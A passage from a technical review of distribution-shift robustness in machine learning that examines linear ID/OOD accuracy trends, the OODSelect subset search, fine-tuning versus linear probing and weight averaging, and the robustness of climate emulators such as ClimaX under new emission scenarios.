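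Question answering has the same problem. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared models' results on OOD datasets with their known reliance on particular shortcuts. Some OOD datasets were worse at revealing that reliance than a simple ID test, partly because the ID and OOD datasets shared shortcuts.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that the linear trend disappears when a shift meets their conditions, so they treat a linear trend as evidence that a benchmark is misspecified. Most of the datasets they audited from DomainBed and WILDS still showed the trend. For example, on the standard splits of three DomainBed datasets, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 0.81 for PACS (tested on sketches), 0.95 for VLCS (tested on photographs from a different collection) and 0.89 for Terra Incognita (tested on wildlife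 at a new camera location).

A linear trend is weaker evidence of a misspecified benchmark than it seems, though. As the previous section showed, classifiers that rely equally on a shortcut can stay on a line even when the shortcut reverses. A linear trend could therefore mean either that the shift left the shortcut intact or that every model relied on it equally. Teney and colleagues' work gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. The absence of a trend doesn't prove that a benchmark is a good test for shortcuts either, since isotropic noise can also break a linear trend.

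A benchmark that is misspecified in this sense can still be a fair test of a model that will only be used on data where the shortcut works. To find better tests for shortcuts, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt old associations. For climate emulators, the ESM experiments with a warmer ocean and fixed carbon dioxide disrupt such associations deliberately.

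### Searching for a reversed subset

Average accuracy can hide the cases on which a shortcut fails. Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. On 70 of 100 OOD images, they score 50%, 70% and 90%. On the other 30, they score 80%, 60% and 40%. Their overall OOD accuracies are 59%, 67% and 75%, so the average rises with ID accuracy even though the model with the highest ID accuracy does worst on those 30 images.

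Salaudeen and colleagues, in their paper on aggregation, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such images:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same ID data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out ID data.
2. Record whether each model classifies each OOD example correctly.
3. Fix a subset size, $S$, and look for the $S$ examples on which the correlation between the models' ID and OOD accuracies (on the probit scale) is lowest.
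4. Measure the correlation on those examples again, using models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all in step 3. OODSelect instead gives each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\text{corr}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term pushes the correlation down, and the second keeps the total weight close to $S$.

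Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They count a correlation below about −0.3 as a reversal. The table gives the largest subset that met this threshold for each dataset. It also includes the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| OOD test | Full set | Correlation, full set | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
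|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
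| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-rays are the strongest case, with a correlation of −0.97 and a rank correlation of −0.98 on a subset of 40,000, more than half the test set. Salaudeen and colleagues report that using rank correlation doesn't change their conclusions, but their table doesn't support this for PACS or hospital 5, where the rank correlation on the subset is positive. A minority of models with extreme scores probably produced the apparent reversal in those two cases. At hospital 5, however, both measures are clearly negative on another subset of 15,000 images, about a tenth of the set.

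The correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 on the full Camelyon17 sets also look inconsistent with the scatter that Miller and colleagues found. But the pools of models differ, and a pool that includes some very weak models can have a high overall correlation even if its best models are scattered. The rank correlations on the full sets are lower, at 0.81 and 0.48.

### Could the search create the reversal?

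OODSelect chooses examples after seeing which models got them wrong, so it might find a reversal in any dataset. If every error were due to chance, a set of 70,000 images would still contain many on which the weaker models happened to do better, and the search would pick them out.

Step 4 is the main protection against this. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to choose settings and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation, since lucky errors wouldn't recur in new models. But a new model might be a near copy of an old one, so they also repeated the test with separate architecture families, for example by selecting examples with ResNets and measuring the correlation with vision transformers. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusion, at least for the chest X-rays, the example they show.

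They also compared OODSelect with other ways of choosing subsets. Random subsets usually kept a strong positive correlation. When subsets contained the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation was mostly near zero for small subsets and positive for large ones. For 55,000 chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.84 on the hardest examples and −0.46 on those that OODSelect chose. Difficulty therefore can't explain that reversal, although it may contribute elsewhere. On the 2,500 hardest images from hospital 5, the rank correlation was −0.74, while it was positive on the OODSelect subset of the same size.

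Wrong labels in the test set could also cause a reversal. In a two-class task, a model that is right 90% of the time will match a wrong label 10% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time will match it 20% of the time, so the better model scores lower on mislabelled images. But wrong labels should have this effect on any model, and Salaudeen and colleagues found positive correlations, from 0.62 upwards, for vision-language models that hadn't been specifically trained on the ID data. This makes wrong labels a less likely explanation and fits the idea that the reversal comes from something models learn from the ID data. They warn against concluding that vision-language models are robust, because both test sets may be new to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

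The controls are good evidence that the reversals are real for many of these examples, but the size of a subset is easy to misread. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. This is true of the models' average score on that subset, but not necessarily of each patient in it. If we add 40 images that all three models get right to the 30 on which they scored 80%, 60% and 40%, their scores become 91%, 83% and 74%. The correlation is still almost exactly −1 and the subset has more than doubled in size, even though the better models do no worse on any of the added images. The correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy the better models lose.

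Salaudeen and colleagues held out models but not examples, so their results don't show that anyone could recognise the affected cases in advance. Patient records for the chest X-rays showed one category of pleural condition (affecting the lining around the lungs) in 68% of the selected subset, against 61% of the full set. The subset also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. Most of the other datasets have no such records. When they used AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images, they got suggestions such as frost and motion blur for the wildlife photographs, but the approach didn't work consistently.

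### Does success on one OOD test carry over to another?

Since ID accuracy can mislead, a model could instead be chosen by its score on an OOD test, but this helps only if success under one shift predicts success under others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) investigated this with two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to judge how two sentences are logically related, for example whether one follows from the other. The researchers fine-tuned each model on at most 128 examples from either the SNLI or the MNLI dataset and used seven other datasets as OOD tests.

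Scores on two OOD tests may rise together merely because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured ID and OOD accuracy at several checkpoints $t$ during fine-tuning and fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts accuracy on OOD test $d$ from ID accuracy. They then correlated what was left over:

$$e^d_t = s^d_t - f^d(s^{\text{ID}}_t), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

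The leftover, $e^d_t$, resembles effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from checkpoints of the same model instead of from different models. If a checkpoint scores 74% on one test where the curve predicts 70%, and 57% on another where it predicts 60%, its leftovers are +4 and −3 percentage points. If checkpoints that score above the curve on one test tend to score below it on the other, the partial correlation $\rho$ is negative.

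Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern in how results on different tests correlate. The same two tests could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations didn't become consistently stronger in larger models. If this applies to emulators, one that does well on an unusually warm decade could still do poorly with an unfamiliar mix of aerosols.

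The evidence is limited to one language task and to models that are small by current standards. Comparing checkpoints from the same fine-tuning run is also little help in choosing between different models. And some of the tests were too hard to be informative. Every OPT model averaged between 49.9% and 52.2% on the WNLI test, where guessing gives 50%, so most of the variation between each model's checkpoints was probably noise.

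The final scores of the largest models, after fine-tuning on SNLI, provide a simpler comparison:

| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo2 differ by only two points in-distribution, but OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail and OLMo2 leads by 20 on PAWS. Both gaps are much larger than the variation between training runs, so someone who tested on only one of these datasets could confidently pick the wrong model for the other.

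## Pre-training, model size and local spatial priors

Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 on a few examples, after the models' developers had trained them on huge amounts of text, a stage called pre-training. A large model pre-trained for this kind of adaptation is a foundation model. By contrast, most of the evidence for the linear trend comes from models trained only on the task's own data. Pre-training also makes the term "OOD" harder to apply. A test on 2080 still counts as OOD for an emulator fine-tuned on the past, even if its pre-training data included simulations of a warmer world.

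### What pre-training can supply

Pre-training can help by covering conditions that the task data lack, such as a world 3 °C warmer. It can also teach a model invariance, which means giving the same answer when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. For example, if the task data come from a camera fixed to a tree, they show every deer from the same angle, but pre-training on a broad collection of photographs can teach the model to recognize deer from other angles.

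A linear model shows why this help should have limits. With squared error, each training step changes the weights $w$ by a multiple of $(y - w^\top x)\,x$. If aerosol emissions are zero throughout the task data, the weight on aerosols keeps its starting value, which is arbitrary in a model trained from scratch but may be a good one in a pre-trained model. But if a shortcut predicts the target in the task data, training pushes its weight towards the value with the lowest ID error, wherever it started. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) makes the same distinction using logistic regression and supports it with experiments on synthetic and natural shifts. Its rule of thumb is that pre-training can help a model extrapolate but doesn't fix failures caused by biases in the task data.

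Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on three tasks, and on all three these models were more accurate than models trained from scratch, both ID and OOD. On CIFAR-10.2 and the FMoW satellite images, both groups of models fell on the same line, so the pre-trained models' OOD gain was about what their ID gain predicted. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, the pre-trained models followed a different and tighter line, with an $R^2$ of 0.88 instead of 0.54. The strength of the penalty on large weights during fine-tuning also affected this line.

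They conjecture, without testing it, that pre-training on ImageNet makes models invariant to the camera's viewpoint, which would help with images from a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

Skipping fine-tuning had a clearer effect. CIFAR-10's classes also occur in ImageNet, so Miller and colleagues could test ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 images by restricting their predictions to the relevant classes. These models had never trained on CIFAR-10, and their accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 were closer than the usual linear trend predicts. A gap remained, which suggests that CIFAR-10.2 is somewhat harder for current methods and that training on CIFAR-10 accounts for only part of the usual drop in accuracy.

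### Robustness lost during fine-tuning

Pre-trained models that are off the line before fine-tuning are often on it afterwards. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) tracked this change by testing models after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Effective robustness, the OOD accuracy above what the line predicts, rose at first and then faded. By the end of training it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes.

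OOD accuracy kept rising throughout, which is easy to miss. Their baseline for CIFAR-10.1 is

$$\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = 0.832\,\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) - 0.474$$

This predicts 79.5% OOD accuracy for a model with 90% ID accuracy and 87.8% for one with 95%. Suppose a model goes from 90% ID and 83% OOD to 95% ID and 88% OOD. Its effective robustness falls from 3.5 points to 0.2, but its OOD accuracy rises by five points. Someone choosing between the two checkpoints should take the later one.

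Larger models and models pre-trained on larger, more varied data had higher peaks. Models at their peak also made different mistakes from standard ImageNet models. The standard models all misclassified the same 4.8% of the test images, and the best effectively robust model classified a tenth of those correctly. This fits Mania and Sra's explanation of the linear trend, which requires models to fail on mostly the same images.

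One experiment suggests that effective robustness does not fade during fine-tuning because the network forgets its pre-training data. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned a small network on CIFAR-10 after pre-training it on ImageNet, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, that accuracy fell only to 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it had without them.

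### Distorted features

Fine-tuning can also lower OOD accuracy itself, compared with a gentler way of adapting the same model. A network consists of layers that compute features and a last layer, the head, that turns features into an answer. Full fine-tuning changes everything, while linear probing freezes the features and trains only the head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed both in a two-layer linear network, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, where $B$ computes the features and $v$ is the head. For one training example, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

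$$2\,(v^\top Bx - y)\,v x^\top$$

The features $Bu$ don't change for any direction $u$ perpendicular to every training input $x$, because $x^\top u = 0$. But the head adapts to features that have changed in the other directions.

A small example shows how fine-tuning can distort a good pre-trained feature. Let the truth be $y = x_1 + x_2$, and suppose pre-training has already found the ideal feature, $h = x_1 + x_2$. The model predicts $vh$, where the head $v$ starts at 0. Let $b_1$ be the feature's weight on $x_1$, which starts at 1. In the task data $x_2$ is always zero, so fine-tuning changes only $v$ and $b_1$, and it stops when $vb_1 = 1$. With very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its initial value of −1, so training ends at $v = 0.786$ and $b_1 = 1.272$. The model now fits the task data perfectly, but the feature's weight on $x_2$ is still 1, so when $x_2$ is not zero the model predicts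 $x_1 + 0.786x_2$ instead of $x_1 + x_2$. If the head starts at 2, the model ends up predicting $x_1 + 1.82x_2$.

Linear probing changes only the head, reaches $v = 1$ and predicts correctly everywhere. If full fine-tuning starts from that head, the error is zero and the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend probing first and fine-tuning afterwards. They compared the three methods on ten shifts, including one that tested models on satellite images from Africa and Europe after fine-tuning on images from North America.

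| Method | ID, average | OOD, average | CIFAR-10.1 | Satellite, new continents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 92.3% | 32.0% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 82.7% | 36.6% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% | 93.5% | 36.8% |

Of the first two methods, full fine-tuning has higher ID accuracy but lower OOD accuracy on average. It beat probing OOD only on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test sets that closely resemble the originals. With a weaker pre-trained network, it also won on a larger shift, with 71% OOD accuracy against 66% for probing. The reversal therefore needs both good features and a large shift. Stopping fine-tuning early didn't remove it, even when the researchers used OOD accuracy to choose the stopping point (61.3% against 67.1% for probing).

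The evidence for the mechanism only partly matches the theory. In one of the animal datasets, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images only about 13% further than those of OOD images, whereas in the linear model, features don't move at all in directions absent from the fine-tuning data. Probing before fine-tuning did reduce the movement, as the theory predicts, by a factor of roughly twenty.

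### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, tried to keep the benefits of both the original and the fine-tuned model. They worked mainly with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without fine-tuning ("zero-shot") by choosing the class whose caption, such as "a photo of a lemon", fits the image best.

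Results for CLIP show that freezing the pre-trained features doesn't always preserve accuracy under distribution shift. Training only a new head on ImageNet raised accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% on ImageNet and from 70.1% to 75.9% on ImageNet-V2. But accuracy fell on all four test sets that differ more from ImageNet, including from 88.9% to 84.2% on ImageNet-R. Distorted features can't explain these drops, because the features never changed. A more likely explanation is that the new head relies on patterns specific to ImageNet.

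Their method takes the original weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$ and mixes them:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Averaging the two models' weights is the same as averaging their outputs when only the head has changed. This isn't guaranteed when the whole network has changed, and averaging the weights of two separately trained networks typically produces a network no better than an untrained one. Averaging apparently works here because the fine-tuned network started from the original, and accuracy stays high along the straight path between them. With $\alpha = 0.5$, averaging raised OOD accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on FMoW and 6.2 on wildlife photographs, and lowered ID accuracy by at most 0.3 points on the six additional shifts tested.

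Wortsman and colleagues also found that small changes in fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate, could change OOD accuracy a lot, and that ID accuracy didn't identify the best settings. A fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5 was close to the best value in most of their experiments, which makes it attractive for a developer without OOD data.

### Foundation models for satellite images

These methods date from 2021 and 2022 and mostly concern photographs. Satellite images should suit specialised pre-training, since they are abundant and few have labels. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight geospatial foundation models on 11 tasks, with shifts in time, place, sensor, scale and data source. The models did around 20% worse OOD regardless of their architecture, size, pre-training or fine-tuning strategy. They were about as robust as general-purpose vision models and even models trained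 from scratch on labelled data.

Pre-training can still help despite this. If every model lost exactly 20% of its accuracy, one scoring 80% would fall to 64% and one scoring 70% would fall to 56%, so a model that gained ID accuracy from pre-training would still score higher under shift. Pre-training would have moved it along the line, as it did for Miller and colleagues' satellite models. However, the ranking by effective robustness changed with the type of shift. Under full fine-tuning, each of the top three models came first on one or two types.

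Fine-tuning might have destroyed an advantage that the pre-trained models started with. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this by freezing 16 image encoders and training only small output layers on top. When simulated clouds and other corruptions were added to the test images, encoders pre-trained on satellite images were no more stable than those pre-trained on ImageNet. By the third severity level, the ranking on clean images did little to predict the ranking on corrupted ones.

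The satellite encoders also became more overconfident under cloud. On two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, both groups had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.02 on clean images. At the third level of cloud, the gap was 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the general ones. Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite encoders' features changed less under corruption but lost just as much information about the task, so stable features aren't necessarily a sign of robustness.

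The benefit of pre-training probably also depends on the amount of task data. Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) benchmarked pre-trained models on five environmental tasks and found that pre-training tended to improve robustness when task data were limited. A comparison that uses only large labelled datasets could miss this benefit.

### A transformer and a linear model on fake news

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) compared a pre-trained transformer with much simpler models on a widely used collection of real and fake news. All the real articles came from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets, so a model can succeed by recognising the publisher's style. Verma removed the agency's name and duplicate articles, then tested the models on a random split, new topics and later dates.

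The transformer was DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters. The linear models used word and word-pair frequencies. Average precision measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | Random split (ID) | New topics | Later dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 1.0000 | 0.8711 | 0.9999 |
| Selected linear model | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 0.9964 |
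| Logistic regression (also linear) | 0.9985 | 0.9018 | 0.9897 |

DistilBERT lost 12.9 points of average precision on new topics and the selected linear model lost 5.2, which reversed their ranking. Average precision depends on how common fake articles are, and their share fell from 46% in the random test to 12% in the topic test. That can't explain much of the losses, since the share was about as low in the test on later dates, where both models did well. The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the share, also fell further for DistilBERT (from 1.000 to 0.965) than for the linear model (from 0.9995 to 0.987).

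DistilBERT's validation score did not predict its failure on new topics. Its F1, which penalises both missed fakes and false alarms, was 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training topics but 0.26 on the new topics, where it labelled almost everything fake. Verma attributes the success on later dates to publishers' styles, which hardly changed over the period. Similarly, testing an emulator on later years can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut becomes less reliable in those years.

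The transformer's extra capacity may not be to blame, although Verma argues that it is. Logistic regression lost 9.7 points, nearly twice as much as the other linear model. DistilBERT averaged 0.861 on new topics over five training runs, but its best run reached 0.923, which beats logistic regression. DistilBERT also differed from the linear models in pre-training and architecture as well as size, and Verma left punctuation and digits only in its text. Verma argues that this richer input could only favour DistilBERT, but that isn't certain, since punctuation may help to identify the publisher.

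None of the models had learned much about telling true statements from false ones. On a separate collection of fact-checked political statements, DistilBERT and the two linear models all performed close to chance, with DistilBERT very slightly ahead.

### When a local prior helps

Designers of climate emulators usually choose between convolution and attention. A convolutional network has a local spatial prior, so each layer combines only neighbouring grid cells and uses the same weights everywhere on the map.

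This should help when a shift moves familiar patterns to new places. If storms that used to cross at 40° north move to 50°, a filter that learned how a front produces rain will apply the same rule there. A transformer can learn a rule that works everywhere, but its structure doesn't require it to do so if its training data contain few storms at 50°.

The assumption is only roughly true of the Earth. On a regular latitude-longitude grid, a cell at 60° north is half as wide as one at the equator, so the same filter covers half the east-west distance there. Mountains and coasts also cause the same weather conditions to produce different rainfall in different places.

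Distant influences are a bigger problem. On the 96 by 144 grid used earlier, Indonesia is about 64 cells west of Peru. Each layer of three-cell filters extends the network's reach by one cell, so a plain convolutional network would need about 64 layers to connect them. A U-Net that halves the map's resolution four times reduces the distance to four cells, so it differs much less from attention in this respect.

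A wide receptive field can also hurt accuracy after a shift. It lets a network learn a statistical link between the Pacific and rainfall on a distant continent. That link is a useful feature if it persists in a warmer climate, but a shortcut that causes errors if it weakens enough or reverses. A network with a receptive field too small to include the Pacific gets neither the benefit nor the errors, so locality alone doesn't determine which architecture will be more robust.

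### Ten architectures in an idealised atmosphere

*Investigating Inductive Biases for Machine Learning Emulation of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings* (Lassen, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) compares architectures on a problem where distant influences matter. In winter, strong winds circle the pole in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above most weather. Planet-sized waves rising from below sometimes disrupt these winds, an event called a sudden stratospheric warming.

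The researchers used Isca, a framework for simplified atmospheric models, to run two dry simulations that differed only in an added heating pattern. One simulation had no such warmings, and the other had frequent ones. They trained convolutional, transformer and graph networks to predict temperature and wind three hours ahead. For each architecture in each simulation, they tried 50 configurations and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

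Some networks treated the atmosphere as a stack of flat maps (2D), while others also applied their filters or attention across height (3D). The table gives each network's number of parameters and its average error in the stratosphere's east-west wind, in metres per second, for the simulation with warmings.

| Network | No warmings | With warmings | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D U-Net | 0.252 | 0.419 | 147 million |
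| 2D transformer, global attention | 0.244 | 0.395 | 214 million |
| 3D U-Net | 0.152 | 0.214 | 5 million |
| 3D transformer, global attention | 0.122 | 0.181 | 134 million |

With warmings, going from 2D to 3D cut the error by 49% for the U-Net and 54% for the transformer, while going from the U-Net to the transformer cut it by 6% in 2D and 15% in 3D. Explicit vertical structure mattered much more than the choice between convolution and attention. The 3D U-Net had about a thirtieth as many parameters as the 2D version, so size can't explain its advantage, though it could explain why the 3D transformer did better than the 3D U-Net.

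Another of their transformers, Swin, restricts attention to local windows. In 3D without warmings, its wind error was 0.132, close to the 0.122 for global attention. With warmings, the gap widened (0.244 against 0.181), as expected if planet-sized waves put local attention at a disadvantage. But in 2D with warmings, Swin did slightly better than global attention, so the evidence is mixed.

Lassen and colleagues trained and tested each network within the same simulation, so these results don't measure robustness to shift. To measure it, they could have taken the networks trained on the quiet simulation and tested them on the disturbed one. They did find a reason not to rely on average error alone, because even strong networks misplaced part of the force that waves exert on the stratospheric winds. The error in that force depends on how errors in wind and temperature combine.

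### What an experiment must hold fixed

ClimaX is large, pre-trained and attention-based. Any of these properties, or simply its low ID error, could explain its high relative degradation in Agana Navarro and colleagues' tests. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

| Suspected cause | Vary | Hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attention or convolution layers | Parameters, training computation, pre-training, treatment of height |
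| Size | Width or depth of one architecture | Architecture, task data, pre-training |
| Pre-training | Pre-trained or random starting weights | Architecture, size, task data, fine-tuning method |

All three comparisons need the same input variables and preprocessing, the same tuning effort, the same rule for choosing a checkpoint, and several training runs per model. Researchers should also compare models with similar ID accuracy, or at least report OOD error alongside relative degradation. For pre-trained models, they need to check whether the pre-training data already contain the test conditions.

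Scores collected from different papers are a poor basis for comparing architectures. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) audited 152 papers and found that reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark sometimes differed by more than ten points. Readers could easily mistake a gap that large for an effect of architecture.

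The causes may also interact. For example, pre-training might help a transformer more than a convolutional network, because the transformer has to learn more about spatial structure from data. Testing two architectures at two sizes, with and without pre-training, gives eight combinations, so training each five times would take 40 runs.

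## Three emulators trained only on the historical climate

Agana Navarro and colleagues trained three emulators, a U-Net, a ConvLSTM and ClimaX, on simulated climate from 1850 to 2014, then tested them on later years and on two emission scenarios. ClimaX had the lowest error in every test, so it still ranked first after the shift, but its error also increased by the largest percentage each time. They suggest that ClimaX's global attention generalizes less well to new emission levels than the local spatial priors of the convolutional networks.

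### Training on the past alone

In ClimateSet, Kaltenborn and colleagues trained each emulator on the historical simulation and three scenarios (SSP1-2.6, SSP3-7.0 and SSP5-8.5), then tested it on SSP2-4.5. As in ClimateBench, the test scenario lies between the training scenarios. To test extrapolation, Agana Navarro and colleagues used ClimateSet data from two ESMs, EC-Earth3 and MPI-ESM1-2-HR, but trained only on the historical simulation. Their ID test uses randomly held-out data from 1850 to 2014, and their OOD tests use the years 2015 to 2023 and the simulations of SSP1-2.6 and SSP5-8.5.

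The error is an RMSE that weights each grid cell by its area. For a map with $H$ rows and $W$ columns,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} L_i\,(\hat y_{ij} - y_{ij})^2}, \qquad L_i = \frac{\cos(\text{lat}_i)}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k}\cos(\text{lat}_k)}$$

where $\hat y_{ij}$ is the prediction for a cell and $y_{ij}$ is the ESM's value.

### What ClimaX learned in pre-training

Nguyen, Brandstetter and colleagues (2023) pre-trained ClimaX on historical simulations from five climate models, with a snapshot of the atmosphere every six hours from 1850 to 2015. For each example, they gave the network a snapshot and a lead time, chosen at random between 6 and 168 hours, and trained it to predict the snapshot that far ahead.

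Climate models don't all supply the same variables, so ClimaX splits each variable's map into patches separately. An attention step then merges the variables at each location into one list of numbers, and eight more attention layers relate the locations to one another.

This pre-training didn't teach ClimaX how emissions change the climate. Its inputs didn't include emissions, its variables didn't include precipitation, and its longest forecast was a week. To adapt it to climate projection, Nguyen and colleagues kept the pre-trained attention layers and replaced the input and output layers with untrained ones. Agana Navarro and colleagues followed this procedure and fine-tuned the network on data from 1850 to 2014.

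### Accurate but less stable

The table shows the percentage change in each emulator's error from the ID test to each OOD test. T is surface air temperature and P is precipitation.

| ESM and test | U-Net, T | ConvLSTM, T | ClimaX, T | U-Net, P | ConvLSTM, P | ClimaX, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC-Earth3, 2015–2023 | −2.90 | −3.55 | +4.82 | +2.31 | +1.92 | +5.18 |
| EC-Earth3, SSP1-2.6 | −3.58 | −4.23 | +4.61 | +4.18 | +3.77 | +4.76 |
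| EC-Earth3, SSP5-8.5 | −3.92 | −4.57 | +8.18 | +7.15 | +6.74 | +8.44 |
| MPI-ESM1-2-HR, 2015–2023 | −1.28 | −1.97 | +2.61 | +1.59 | +0.43 | +2.83 |
| MPI-ESM1-2-HR, SSP1-2.6 | −1.92 | −2.61 | +4.18 | +3.05 | +1.88 | +3.99 |
| MPI-ESM1-2-HR, SSP5-8.5 | −2.69 | −3.37 | +6.27 | +4.72 | +3.53 | +6.85 |

Precipitation errors rose for every emulator, and rose most under SSP5-8.5. Temperature errors rose for ClimaX but fell for the other two. Agana Navarro and colleagues think the results differ because temperature follows emissions fairly directly, while rainfall depends on thresholds and on where moisture converges. They warn that an emulator judged on temperature alone may look more robust than it is.

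An agency choosing by ID error would have picked ClimaX, which was the right choice in all of these tests. It is unclear whether ClimaX's larger percentage increases in error reveal a weakness, partly because its starting error is the smallest, so the same absolute increase is a larger percentage. For EC-Earth3 precipitation under SSP5-8.5, ClimaX's error rose by 0.067, from 0.793 to 0.860. U-Net's 7.15% increase would be the same absolute amount if its error started at 0.94, and more if it started higher. For ConvLSTM, the matching starting error is 0.99. Under SSP1-2.6, the matching starting errors for EC-Earth3 are 0.90 for U-Net and 1.00 for ConvLSTM.

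A small denominator is a less likely explanation for the other precipitation results. For MPI-ESM1-2-HR under SSP5-8.5, ClimaX's error rose from 0.834 to 0.892. For their errors to rise by as much, U-Net would have had to start at about 1.2 and the ConvLSTM at about 1.6. For 2015 to 2023, both networks would have had to start at about 1.5 or higher for both ESMs. Errors that large would probably be worse than those of an emulator that always predicts the average. A small denominator also can't explain why ClimaX's temperature errors rose while the others fell, because it doesn't affect the direction of a change.

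### Emulators with very little skill

An error of 0.8 is very high for this task. Kaltenborn and colleagues trained each model three times on the standard ClimateSet split, and the average error for EC-Earth3 precipitation was 0.218 for ClimaX, 0.281 for U-Net and 0.359 for the ConvLSTM.

These numbers aren't in degrees or millimetres. ClimaX's temperature error in the same experiment was 0.220, almost identical to its precipitation error, which would be an unlikely coincidence if both were in physical units. *PEAR* (2025), which presents a transformer for weather forecasting and also tests it on ClimateSet, states that it computes the error on normalised labels. The usual normalisation subtracts the training data's mean and divides by their standard deviation. With this normalisation, an emulator that ignores emissions and always predicts the mean has an RMSE of about 1 on ID data (the area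 weights keep it from being exactly 1).

On that scale, an emulator accounts for roughly $1 - \text{RMSE}^2$ of the variance. An error of 0.218 corresponds to 95% and 0.793 to 37%. ClimaX's precipitation error for MPI-ESM1-2-HR, 0.834, corresponds to 30%. The other two emulators did worse than ClimaX, and the ConvLSTM's errors for this ESM were close to 1. If Agana Navarro and colleagues normalised their data in the usual way, the convolutional networks hardly outperformed a constant prediction.

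The gap between U-Net and the ConvLSTM is nearly the same in every test. For temperature, it is 0.65 percentage points in all three tests with EC-Earth3, and 0.69, 0.69 and 0.68 with MPI-ESM1-2-HR. For precipitation, it stays between 0.39 and 0.41 with one ESM and between 1.16 and 1.19 with the other. If the two architectures had each learned their own response to emissions, the gap would be unlikely to stay this constant from a low-emission future to a very high one. Most of their error probably came from variation that neither network could predict. In that case, the changes in their errors mainly reflect the test data and provide little evidence about convolution.

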